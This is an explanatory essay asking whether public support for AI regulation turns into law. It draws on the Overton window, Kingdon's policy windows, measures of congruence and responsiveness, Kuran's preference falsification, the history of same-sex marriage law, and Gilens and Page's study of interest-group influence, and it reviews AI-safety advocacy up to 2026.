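# The Overton window and whether public opinion becomes AI law

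## The Overton window and how law is compared with public opinion

Large majorities in the United States and elsewhere tell pollsters that they want governments to regulate artificial intelligence, yet legislatures have passed few binding laws on AI safety. Commentators often explain such gaps with the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without voters thinking them too extreme to hold office. On this view, AI laws will pass once they are acceptable enough. Whether that is right depends on the evidence and on what "acceptable" means, and people have used Joseph Overton's idea quite loosely. Voters can find a policy acceptable without favoring it, and even a policy that most of them favor may not become law.

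### Overton's model

Overton was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors wondered why they should give money to a body that could not pass laws when they could give it to politicians who could. Overton answered that politicians cannot pass whatever they like either. They pick from a narrow set of options, and a think tank can try to change that set. He made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window, but the Mackinac Center recalls that the brochure was too expensive to produce. He called his idea the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues renamed it after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

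Overton never wrote his model down, according to a history of the term in The New Republic, so it is known from his colleagues' accounts. Russell (2006) is the earliest of these for a general audience, and the fullest are by Joseph Lehman, a friend of Overton's who later ran the Mackinac Center.

The Overton window starts with a scale that orders all the options in one area of policy by how much government intervention they involve. Overton, a libertarian, ran his scale from "less free" at the bottom to "more free" at the top. Lehman (2009) explains that he made it vertical so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. For schooling, the bottom might be a rule that every child attends a federally controlled school, and the top might be no government policy on schooling at all. Charter schools, vouchers and regulated home schooling fall somewhere between. An option's place on the scale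 doesn't indicate its merit, just as listing tax rates from 100 percent to zero doesn't show which rate is best.

The Overton window is the range of neighbouring options on the scale that are politically safe at any one time. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman calls a policy safe if supporting it does not put a lawmaker's re-election at risk. A legislator who wants another term will not propose tripling or abolishing the income tax, even if one of those would be the better policy. Lehman trusts elected officials to judge where the window's edges lie, since they won office by guessing well what their voters would tolerate.

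The Overton window theory also claims that politicians mostly follow the public, and this is the claim that matters for AI law. In Lehman's 2009 account, changes in society lead to changes in politics, which lead to changes in policy. A leader rarely moves the window alone, and most politicians who step outside it face a hard re-election campaign. The Mackinac Center attributes shifts in the window to families, churches, the media, voluntary associations and think tanks, and to gradual changes in social norms. Crises can move it faster. Lehman gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public quickly accepted forced closures and travel bans it would not have tolerated a few weeks earlier.

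Overton's favourite example was Michigan's schools. In the 1980s, Russell writes, a Michigan politician could back small changes to home-schooling rules but could not seriously propose charter schools. By the time of Russell's essay, charter schools were well established, and in parts of the state a candidate could run on a universal tuition tax credit. The lower edge of the window had also moved, making it risky to propose restricting home schooling.

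The Michigan story is thin evidence for the causal claim, because it is a single case told by an organisation with an interest in the answer. Laura Marsh, who wrote about the window for The New Republic, thought it would be "kind of absurd" to credit Overton alone. On the radio programme On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, she pointed out that Betsy DeVos, a big advocate of school choice, was very active in Michigan politics. The story is consistent with two explanations: public opinion may have shifted first and the law followed, or well-connected advocates may have worked on the law directly.

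The Mackinac Center (2025) has since added a case in which it played no part. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower limits on blood alcohol. It took decades, but all 50 states now have tough penalties for drunk driving, and a politician who proposed to weaken them would be in trouble. Here too, the movement changed public opinion and lobbied at the same time.

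### What later users did to the idea

In 2006 Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer at another free-market think tank, published a list of the stages an idea passes through on its way to legitimacy: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. The progressive blog Daily Kos reprinted it at length as a warning to Democrats, and many people now think of this list as the Overton window itself.

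On Overton's scale the window moves past fixed policies, whereas on Treviño's ladder the idea itself moves, and the rungs measure how well people receive it. The ladder also puts "policy" directly above "popular", but Treviño did not believe that only a small step separated the two. In an email that Daily Kos posted with the article, he described the method as one for "creating political possibilities, not winning elections or passing legislation per se", and complained that critics kept missing the point.

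The second change was that people began to treat the window as a tactic rather than a description. In Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window*, a character explains that putting a false extreme at both ends makes the middle look moderate. The television host Rachel Maddow later told viewers that the way to move the window is to advocate "super-extreme positions" so that slightly less extreme ones sound reasonable. When On the Media put this to Lehman, he rejected it outright, saying the window is "not a negotiating technique". Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, an essay in a politics newsletter, calls the tactical reading a mutant strain, because the original advice was to persuade people that an idea is good, while the tactic, if it works at all, works even when the idea is bad. The New Republic, however, attributes something like the tactic to Overton himself, saying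 that he advised making the case for the unthinkable rather than for small increments. The dispute cannot be settled without anything written by Overton himself, but Russell's early essay supports Lehman's view, since it describes only research, education and argument.

The phrase has also spread from policies to opinions, and then to almost anything. People now use it for what one can say in public without embarrassment, and the Mackinac Center has found it in reviews of men's footwear and of the film *Cats*. Applying it to opinions does some harm, because an opinion can be acceptable when a related policy is not. A senator may be able to say at a hearing, without political damage, that advanced AI could kill a great many people, but still lose the next election for supporting a bill to license AI developers. Only the acceptability of the policy bears on what a legislature enacts, so "Overton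 window" is best kept for policies.

### Acceptability, majority support and salience

It is easy to confuse being inside the Overton window with being popular. The Mackinac Center's own writers refer in one place to what society accepts as legitimate and in another to what is popular. Lehman writes more carefully that advocates must persuade the public "to prefer, or at least accept" a policy. People can accept a policy without preferring it, or prefer one that they don't accept as legitimate.

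School vouchers in Michigan were inside the Overton window but unpopular. Treviño ranked them as "acceptable" in 2006 while admitting that they had recently been heavily defeated in the state. A politician could support vouchers and keep a career, but there were not enough votes to pass them. A policy can also be popular but outside the window. Suppose 60 percent of a state's voters tell a pollster they would ban the training of larger AI models, but they feel mildly about it and will forget it by election day. If the other 40 percent would vote against anyone who proposed the ban because they think only a crank would do so, sensible candidates will avoid it despite its majority support. The Mackinac Center concedes that politicians are bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", so a policy can also be outside the window because lawmakers wrongly believe that their voters would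 punish them for it.

The two camps in that invented state differ in salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A support-or-oppose poll measures which side respondents take, but not whether they would switch parties over the issue or rank AI above rent and health care. Because each voter has only one vote to cover all these issues, 70 percent support at low salience may give a legislator less reason to act than 30 percent support from people who think about little else.

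The window has two further weaknesses as an explanation. First, it is circular if the only way to find its edge is to look at what politicians dare to propose, because it then cannot explain why they propose it. Testing the idea requires a separate measure, such as whether candidates who back a policy lose votes. Second, The New Republic argued that the Republican and Democratic bases now each have their own window and that the country as a whole has none. That may be an overstatement, but a bill that needs votes from both parties has to be safe for politicians in both, and the overlap between the two windows can be much narrower than either one.

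### Kingdon's policy window

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political conditions coincide, so that a law can pass. The idea is different from the Overton window and a decade older. The political scientist John Kingdon developed it in a 1984 book about the US federal government, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains clearly how it works.

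Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, attention shifts suddenly from one issue to the next, often after a dramatic event, and rarely stays long. In the policy stream, specialists spend years working on proposals, circulating papers, holding hearings, and revising in response to criticism, which "softens" an idea until people accept it. To survive, a proposal must seem technically workable, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public, and have a reasonable chance with elected officials. In the politics stream, lawmakers gain a motive to act, perhaps because the national mood has changed or an election has shifted power. Attention moves faster than proposals can be drafted, so advocates do best when they have one ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. These opportunities, called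 policy windows, open often, but most close before anyone uses them.

Overton's condition is one part of Kingdon's. Public acceptability and a fair hearing from politicians are two of the tests a proposal must pass in the policy stream, but passing them does not make it law. A policy can stay inside the Overton window for twenty years without a policy window opening. Kingdon was therefore suspicious of the phrase "an idea whose time has come", because it suggests an unstoppable force and leaves out the conditions that must all hold at the same time.

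Later scholars have found even this too simple, because getting an issue onto the agenda is different from getting a law passed. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which yields a proposal, and a decision window, in which party numbers and the power to block determine whether the proposal becomes law. Signé also reports that Schiff (2024) compared public attention to AI on social media with congressional attention and found that the public led Congress only when the discussion was about economics. Public discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such effect, although policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. The public may therefore have put AI on the agenda without deciding which aspects of it Congress would consider. This finding is also limited to attention,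 which comes long before a vote on legislation.

Kingdon's framework has a weakness much like Overton's, because after a bill has died it is always possible to say that the window was not open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, is sympathetic to the framework but acknowledges the complaint that users often fail to define and measure its main concepts consistently.

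### Congruence and responsiveness

Researchers use two measures to count how often the public gets what it wants, because neither kind of window provides a way to do this. Many arguments about democracy come from confusing the two measures.

Congruence is whether a policy matches what the majority wants. For a single law in a single place the answer is yes or no, and for a group of places it is the share of matches. Responsiveness is how far policy becomes more likely as public support for it rises, whether or not the policy matches the majority. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression, which for a set of states looks like this:

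*Yₙ = α + β·Xₙ + eₙ*

*Yₙ* is 1 if state *n* has the law and 0 if it does not. *Xₙ* is the percentage of its residents who support the law, α is a constant, and *eₙ* stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The slope, β, is the responsiveness. If β is zero, states with high support are no more likely to have the law than states with low support.

Now take five imaginary states in which 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent of people want an AI safety law, and suppose that a state passes one only when support reaches 70 percent. The first three states do nothing and the last two act. Average support is 65 percent. To get the slope, multiply each state's distance from that average by its outcome and add up, which gives 5 + 10 = 15; then divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 100 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 100 = 250. So β is 0.06. Each extra percentage point of support goes with a 6-point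 rise in the chance of a law, which is a steep slope. (The constant comes out at −3.5, so the fitted line gives a state with 60 percent support a 10 percent chance of a law and a state with 70 percent support a 70 percent chance. At 55 percent it gives a chance below zero, which is what happens when one fits a straight line to yes-or-no outcomes.)

Policy in these five states clearly responds to opinion. But a majority in every state supports the law and only two states have it, so congruence is 40 percent.

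Moving the level of support at which states act makes the difference between the measures plainer still:

| Support needed before a state acts | States that act | Slope (points per 1 point of support) | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 4 of 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 65% | 3 of 5 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 2 of 5 | 6 | 40% |
| 75% | 1 of 5 | 4 | 20% |

The slope is the same whether four majorities win or only one does. In the top row, every majority wins but responsiveness is zero, because the law does not vary.

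Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, makes the same point with the minimum wage. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens first want $10, then later want $11. A perfectly responsive government would match the one-dollar change by raising the wage to $12, while a government that ignored citizens would leave it at $11, the wage they now want.

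Matsusaka also checked whether the two measures go together in practice, even though logic does not require it. Legislators' votes and voters' wishes are hard to compare on the same law, because pollsters mostly ask about laws in general terms. Matsusaka therefore used 33 state laws that citizens had challenged in referendums, and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with the referendum results in their own districts. About two-thirds of the votes matched the district's majority. But when Matsusaka compared groups of legislators, such as men and women or upper and lower chambers, the group with the steeper slope was sometimes more congruent, sometimes equally congruent, and sometimes less. The two-thirds figure may not carry over to other subjects, because these laws were controversial and voters had heard a campaign before they voted. But on other subjects too, a study that finds a steep slope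 has not shown that majorities usually win.

Research comparing law with public opinion has not shown that opinion causes policy. Voters sometimes come to support a law after it passes, and an event such as a bad accident can change the views of voters and legislators at the same time.

Strong public support for AI laws that have not passed does not by itself prove that politicians are ignoring public opinion. They may be responding to it but waiting for support from well over half the public.

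### Why the bar might sit above half

Part of the reason could be how laws are made. A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a bill, such as a committee, a governor's veto or a filibuster in the US Senate, where 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. A bill that most people want can fail at any of these points. Preemption is a federal rule that bars states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In the five imaginary states, a preemptive federal law that set no safety rules of its own would leave every state without protection, whatever its residents wanted, so responsiveness and congruence would both be zero.

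There are four serious explanations for the gap between what the public says it wants in polls about AI and what AI law does. In the explanation closest to Overton's, law follows once an idea becomes acceptable, so the present gap is mostly a delay and advocates should keep persuading people. A more sceptical explanation is that organised interests decide policy. If so, the apparent link between opinion and policy should weaken or vanish wherever industry and the majority want different things, and persuading more of the public will achieve little.

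Others hold that majorities do win, but only when voters care enough about the issue and there are few enough veto points. They would expect AI laws to appear first in places where both conditions hold. The remaining explanation is that polls may overstate public demand. Perhaps 70 percent of people support regulating AI only when asked a question they had not thought about, with no mention of drawbacks, and the real demand for any particular law is much lower. In that case the opinion figures in the regression are wrong, and some of the majorities that seem to be losing may not exist.

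## The view that law follows once an idea becomes acceptable

Some advocates of AI regulation think they must first change what people can say about AI in public, and that laws will come afterwards. They know somebody still has to draft bills and count votes. But they think a bill meant to prevent AI from killing everyone will not get a fair hearing as long as a politician risks ridicule for saying that it could.

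Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that when she started organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. By June 2026, three years later, she thought events were proving them wrong. She argues that they made this mistake because people forget how they used to think, so past changes seem inevitable and the next one seems impossible. For example, someone who was uneasy about gay couples in 2000 remembers only having been "kinder than average", and interprets that memory by today's standards.

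Elmore offers no data on forgetting, but the political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) does in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*. He compared the opinions Americans gave interviewers in 1973 with how the same people recalled those opinions in 1982. Their recollections were heavily biased towards the opinions they held in 1982.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advocates have been holding the change back by hedging. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that if advocates present their worry as embarrassing, listeners will treat it that way. Hedging can also look dishonest, because someone who thinks everyone may die but asks only for annual safety reports seems to have another motive. Soares describes a dinner at which the boldest thing the other guests would tell an elected official was that future AI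 might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. Soares wants people to name the danger they believe in, and says they can do so politely. One reader objected that treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious may make the listener feel foolish and stop arguing.

Others in the effective altruism community, a longtime base of support for AI safety work, want a mass movement alongside the policy work. They argue that policy experts can only draft laws that are politically acceptable now, so better drafting still produces weak laws while the Overton window is narrow. They would send organisers to unions, churches and town halls, and look for allies among people who worry mainly about jobs or about a few companies becoming too powerful. They want politicians to seriously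 consider a pause, even if governments choose something else.

### How private worry could become law

All these arguments rely on roughly the same mechanism. Many people, including officials, are worried about AI but keep quiet. Then some respected people voice the worry publicly, which makes it easier for others to agree. A senator, for example, can now quote a Nobel laureate without sounding as if the worry came from science fiction. Politicians take up the position, first in hearings and interviews and later in campaigns. Finally they sponsor bills, and colleagues who would once have avoided those bills can vote for them.

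The economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains why people keep quiet and why they might all speak up at once. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference you don't hold privately, because of how you expect others to react. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that each person weighs the outcome they want, the reputation they will get for saying so, and the discomfort of hiding what they think. One person's voice rarely changes the outcome, so the choice depends mostly on reputation and discomfort. As more people speak out, speaking does less harm to a person's reputation. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will.

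Suppose ten senators all privately want strict rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have. The other seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine colleagues respectively. Only the first senator speaks, so an observer would conclude that the idea has almost no support. Then a retired general's warning makes one of the senators who was waiting for two colleagues a little bolder, so that one is enough. That senator becomes the second to speak, which prompts the other senator who was waiting for two. Each new speaker then prompts the next until all ten have spoken, though none has changed their mind about AI.

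Kuran used a similar example to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe, which had looked secure, fell within months in 1989. Thresholds are private, so a group on the edge of a sudden change looks like a group that is nowhere near one. The theory implies that changes can be sudden, but it can't be used to predict when they will come. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since any surprise can be explained by preferences that people had hidden.

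Large majorities readily tell pollsters that AI worries them, so the public doesn't seem to be hiding much about it. The theory fits officials better. Before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, Soares and co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised it in private, but at the time Soares wrote, none of them would do so publicly. The private praise could reflect hidden agreement or just politeness, and people have warned Soares that politicians say what their supporters want to hear.

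### What people could say in 2023 and in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a passage that Brookings quotes, its signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

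The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, proposed no law. Its stated aim was to make severe concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. A widespread worry becomes common knowledge when each person also knows that the others are worried, and knows that the others know this too. People who won't speak until they know others share their concerns need that knowledge, so the statement was close to a deliberate attempt to start the process Kuran described.

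The effect did not last. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties. Nobody had refuted the warnings. Acceptable ideas can fade because people lose interest, so the window does not move steadily in one direction.

Some later signs were stronger because of who took part. In October 2025, computer scientists, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a call to ban superintelligence until certain conditions were met (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and, according to Anthropic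 co-founder Jack Clark, chief scientists and co-founders of several leading labs. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

A few days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that senior people had given similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's drew more than 100 million. Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as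 hell", though this didn't commit him to any law. Cruz had previously said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and in January 2025 he had asked Elon Musk about killer robots in what Soares heard as a rather dismissive tone.

OpenAI joined in on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements that would depend on how capable a model is. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills that were on their way to the governor. This helps advocates in a way that another scientist's warning doesn't, because a legislator accused of hostility to the industry for proposing binding rules can point out that a leading developer has asked for them. But OpenAI has its own interests. It wants the rules to cover only a handful of large labs,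 and a single national standard could suit it better than many state laws.

These events show that more people were willing to speak, but the reason is less clear. Lehane writes that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills earlier and reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". The White House also seems to have reacted to the technology. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that in October 2025 the White House science adviser dismissed existential risk and its AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by spring 2026 officials were resisting Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to its Mythos model, because they had seen how well it could find ways to attack computer systems. They had changed their minds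 about hacking rather than extinction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that in September President Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing extinction.

Lichtenberg's further explanation is that Coxon's audience was already angry about AI for other reasons. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents to one survey feared higher electricity bills. Coxon's post may also have set off what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If preference falsification had ended and people in September 2026 were saying what they had long thought, the change should last, but if they were repeating what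 they had just heard, it could fade as it did after 2023.

### Checking Elmore's examples

Elmore gives several examples of how far the window had moved by June 2026, but most are weaker than she suggests. The most striking is Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator and presidential candidate, whom she quotes as calling extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Romney was already alarmed about AI in 2023, when KSL ran the headline *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. In 2024 he and four colleagues introduced the bill that Elmore praises. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the bill would have set up a review office to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, a list that leaves out AI escaping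 human control.

Between 2023 and 2026, Romney's language changed more than his worry did. This fits the idea that speaking out had become less risky, but he had also left the Senate and had no election to lose, so his case is weak evidence about the Overton window. Sanders and Cruz are better evidence because they still hold office.

Elmore's example about Sacks does not hold up. Sacks shared a passage from a New York Times essay and added the word "Yes". In Elmore's summary, the passage says that companies should stop developing AI at once if their chief executives' dire warnings are true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, quotes the original, in which the writer Cal Newport accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and says they would stop if they really believed their warnings. Soares, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, took Sacks to be calling the companies' bluff. On that reading, Sacks's view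 is much closer to his position in October 2025 than to support for a pause.

Elmore also writes that Americans now rank danger from AI above abortion and guns. She doesn't name the poll, and such rankings depend heavily on which issues a pollster lists. The polls that politicians quote usually measure which side people are on, not how much the issue matters to them. For example, Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac finding that 74 percent of Americans think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. Elmore calls the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model a "partial pause", but the government lifted them within weeks.

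So she is right that by mid-2026 people spoke about AI in ways her advisers had thought impossible in 2023, but her examples do not show that a pause had entered the Overton window for politicians who face voters.

### The comparison with same-sex marriage

Elmore's main reason for optimism is same-sex marriage, which went from unthinkable to ordinary within her own memory. The polls support her on this. Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid:

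| Year | Support in Gallup's poll | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | Congress passes the Defense of Marriage Act, which denies federal recognition |
| 2004 | 42% | Massachusetts couples marry after a court ruling; voters in 13 states approve constitutional bans |
| 2009 | 40% | Vermont's legislature becomes the first to act without a court order |
| 2011 | 53% | New York's legislature acts |
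| 2015 | 60% | The Supreme Court requires every state to allow the marriages |
| 2022 | 71% | Congress passes the Respect for Marriage Act |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 33 points in 19 years, which is very fast for a moral question. Some politicians were probably hiding their views. Barack Obama opposed same-sex marriage when he ran for president in 2008 and endorsed it in 2012. His adviser David Axelrod later wrote that Obama had privately favoured it all along, though Obama disputed part of that account.

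The law, however, changed mostly through the courts, which legalized same-sex marriage in 39 of the 50 states. Court rulings had legalized it in 26 states before the Supreme Court added the last 13 in June 2015. Legislatures legalized it in eight states (Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont), and voters approved it in Maine, Maryland and Washington. California's legislature passed bills to allow it in 2005 and 2007, but the governor vetoed both. Congress didn't protect same-sex marriages until eleven years after Gallup first found majority support, and even then it did not require states to perform them.

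Public opinion may well have made the judges bolder, and in the 11 states without court orders it clearly helped. But in most of the country, public acceptance did not have to produce a legislative majority, because judges could strike down bans on same-sex marriage as unconstitutional. Courts can't easily do the same for AI safety, because no recognised constitutional right obliges the government to test frontier models, and a judge cannot set up an agency to do it. Rules on frontier AI would also cost some of the world's richest companies a good deal of money, whereas same-sex marriage cost no industry anything.

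The Center for AI Policy, a former advocacy group in Washington, argued that polls often show majority support for a policy years before it becomes law, and gave marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. Two of these count against the argument, because Congress has adopted neither term limits for its members nor universal health insurance, despite decades of favourable polls. Many states have legalised marijuana, but most of the early ones did so by popular vote rather than through their legislatures.

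### Agreeing on the danger without agreeing on a bill

These cases point to the main objection, which is that a legislature that accepts AI is dangerous still has to choose a particular bill, and each bill needs its own majority. Suppose 70 of the 100 US senators want a binding law on frontier AI. Of these, 25 will vote only for a pause, 25 only for mandatory testing and 20 only for making developers pay for harm. No bill gets more than 25 votes. If the last two groups combine their proposals, they have 45 votes, still short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so no law passes even though most senators find the idea acceptable.

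Real politicians were about as divided in 2026. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, while Lehane wanted requirements that OpenAI could meet. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who has sponsored several AI bills, wrote about jobs and data centres as well as safety in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). People who are angry about AI may not care about extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes primaries in North Carolina and California in which safety advocates were on the opposite side from progressives who gave existential risk little weight. A movement focused on electricity bills and jobs could win laws on both without getting the most powerful models regulated.

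Advocates can reply that bargaining only starts once people accept that there is a problem. A senator who takes extinction seriously may accept mandatory testing after failing to get a pause, but one who thinks the worry is silly has no reason to support either. What legislators can say also affects what they put in bills. Romney's 2024 bill left out loss of control, and more support for the bill would not have added it. Transformer, despite its doubts, adds that populism may be the only way for existential risk to get any attention, because strong expert proposals have little chance on their own.

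The reply's claim that a strong law requires acceptance is reasonable. But Elmore's confidence also depends on the remaining steps mostly following on their own once an idea is accepted. The marriage record gives little support for that outside the courts.

### What this view predicts for AI law

If law follows acceptance, sitting politicians of both parties should first start to name the danger without losing votes for it. More of them should then sponsor bills, and the bills should become more explicit about loss of control and more demanding than the ones that failed earlier. Binding federal law should come last, perhaps suddenly, and even where AI companies oppose it.

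The view is hard to refute because it gives no date. It would become less plausible if the talk of 2026 continued for several years without hurting the candidates who joined in, and Congress still passed nothing binding. It would also become less plausible if laws passed only on subjects where the companies had no objection. Even if advocates were right that law follows acceptance, a delay would be a practical problem for them. If Congress took as long over AI as it took over same-sex marriage, it would act more than a decade after a majority formed, and the official at Soares's dinner thought the danger might begin within three years.

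## The view that organised interests outweigh majorities

Other observers doubt that persuading more of the public would achieve much, because they think organised groups decide most of what legislatures do. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of how a few companies can beat millions of voters. Suppose a law requiring outside tests of frontier models would cost each of six companies $50 million a year. Each company then has good reason to pay people to fight it. Everyone would benefit from a somewhat lower chance of disaster, whether or not they helped pass the law. Since one more letter to Congress also hardly matters, most citizens leave the campaigning to others, and legislators who notice this can ignore the public.

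Anyone can blame organised interests when a bill fails, but researchers need data on many policies and a measure of what each side wanted to test whether those interests generally outweigh majorities. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page combined the two in their 2014 paper *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Journalists reported that they had shown the United States to be an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion themselves.

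### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 questions that pollsters had asked national samples between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. The team then searched news reports, government data and congressional records to see whether the government made the change within four years.

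Gilens and Page measured the average citizen's view by estimated support among people on the median income. They measured the affluent view by support at the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. That income is comfortable rather than rich, but they had no polls of millionaires. They argued that the truly wealthy probably differ from the average citizen in the same direction as the affluent, and by more.

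They measured interest groups by counting them. Their list combined the lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as most powerful with ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each policy, the team recorded which groups were for or against it and how strongly, and computed

*alignment = ln(strongly for + ½ · somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ · somewhat against + 1)*

If one union strongly backed an AI testing bill and seven industries strongly opposed it, the score would be ln 2 − ln 8, or about −1.39. An eighth opponent would lower it only to −1.50. The logarithms reflect an assumption that each extra group on a side matters less than the one before.

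The model is a regression like the one for the five imaginary states, but with three slopes:

*Y = α + β₁·(average citizens) + β₂·(affluent citizens) + β₃·(interest groups) + e*

Here *Y* is whether the government made the change, and each slope is an estimate of how much policy responds to one set of preferences when the other two stay the same.

| Whose preferences | Slope when alone in the model | Slope with all three in the model | Chance of adoption as support goes from low to high |
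|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% throughout |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% to 47% |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy well on their own, but their slope falls almost to zero when the model also includes the preferences of the affluent and the positions of organised interests. The standard error is 0.08, so plausible values for the slope run from about −0.13 to 0.19, all far below the slope for the affluent.

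When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups, such as unions, the slope was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for membership groups. An individual business group was no more influential than an individual membership group, but about twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue. Business groups' preferences had a slight negative correlation with those of average citizens. Among the 1,357 proposals on which at least one interest group took a side, most groups opposed the change in 55 percent of cases and favoured it in 36 percent.

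One of their simpler findings doesn't depend on a statistical model and may be the most useful for thinking about AI polls. Changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted happened about 30 percent of the time. That rose to about 43 percent when 80 percent of the public wanted the change, so even proposals with overwhelming support were more likely to fail than to pass.

### Democracy by coincidence

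Gilens and Page concluded that average Americans often get what they want because affluent Americans, whose preferences are highly correlated with theirs, want it too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence".

Suppose a government considers 100 proposals and does what most affluent people want on every one. If most middle-income people agree with the affluent on 90 of the proposals, they get what they want 90 times without having influenced any decision. A researcher who looked only at middle-income opinion would find that policy matched it 90 percent of the time, and might well conclude that the country was a healthy democracy. Middle-income people's lack of influence would show only in the other ten cases.

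Older studies found that US policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page accept those figures but think that majority opinion mostly didn't cause the match.

### Bashir's simulation and Gilens's reply

Omar Bashir, then at Princeton, doubted that Gilens and Page's regression could separate the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent. The two groups' preferences had a raw correlation of 0.94, and of 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had a true slope of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent, and the variables were as correlated as the real ones. In more than a fifth of the 2,500 simulated datasets, the regression estimated average citizens' slope at roughly zero.

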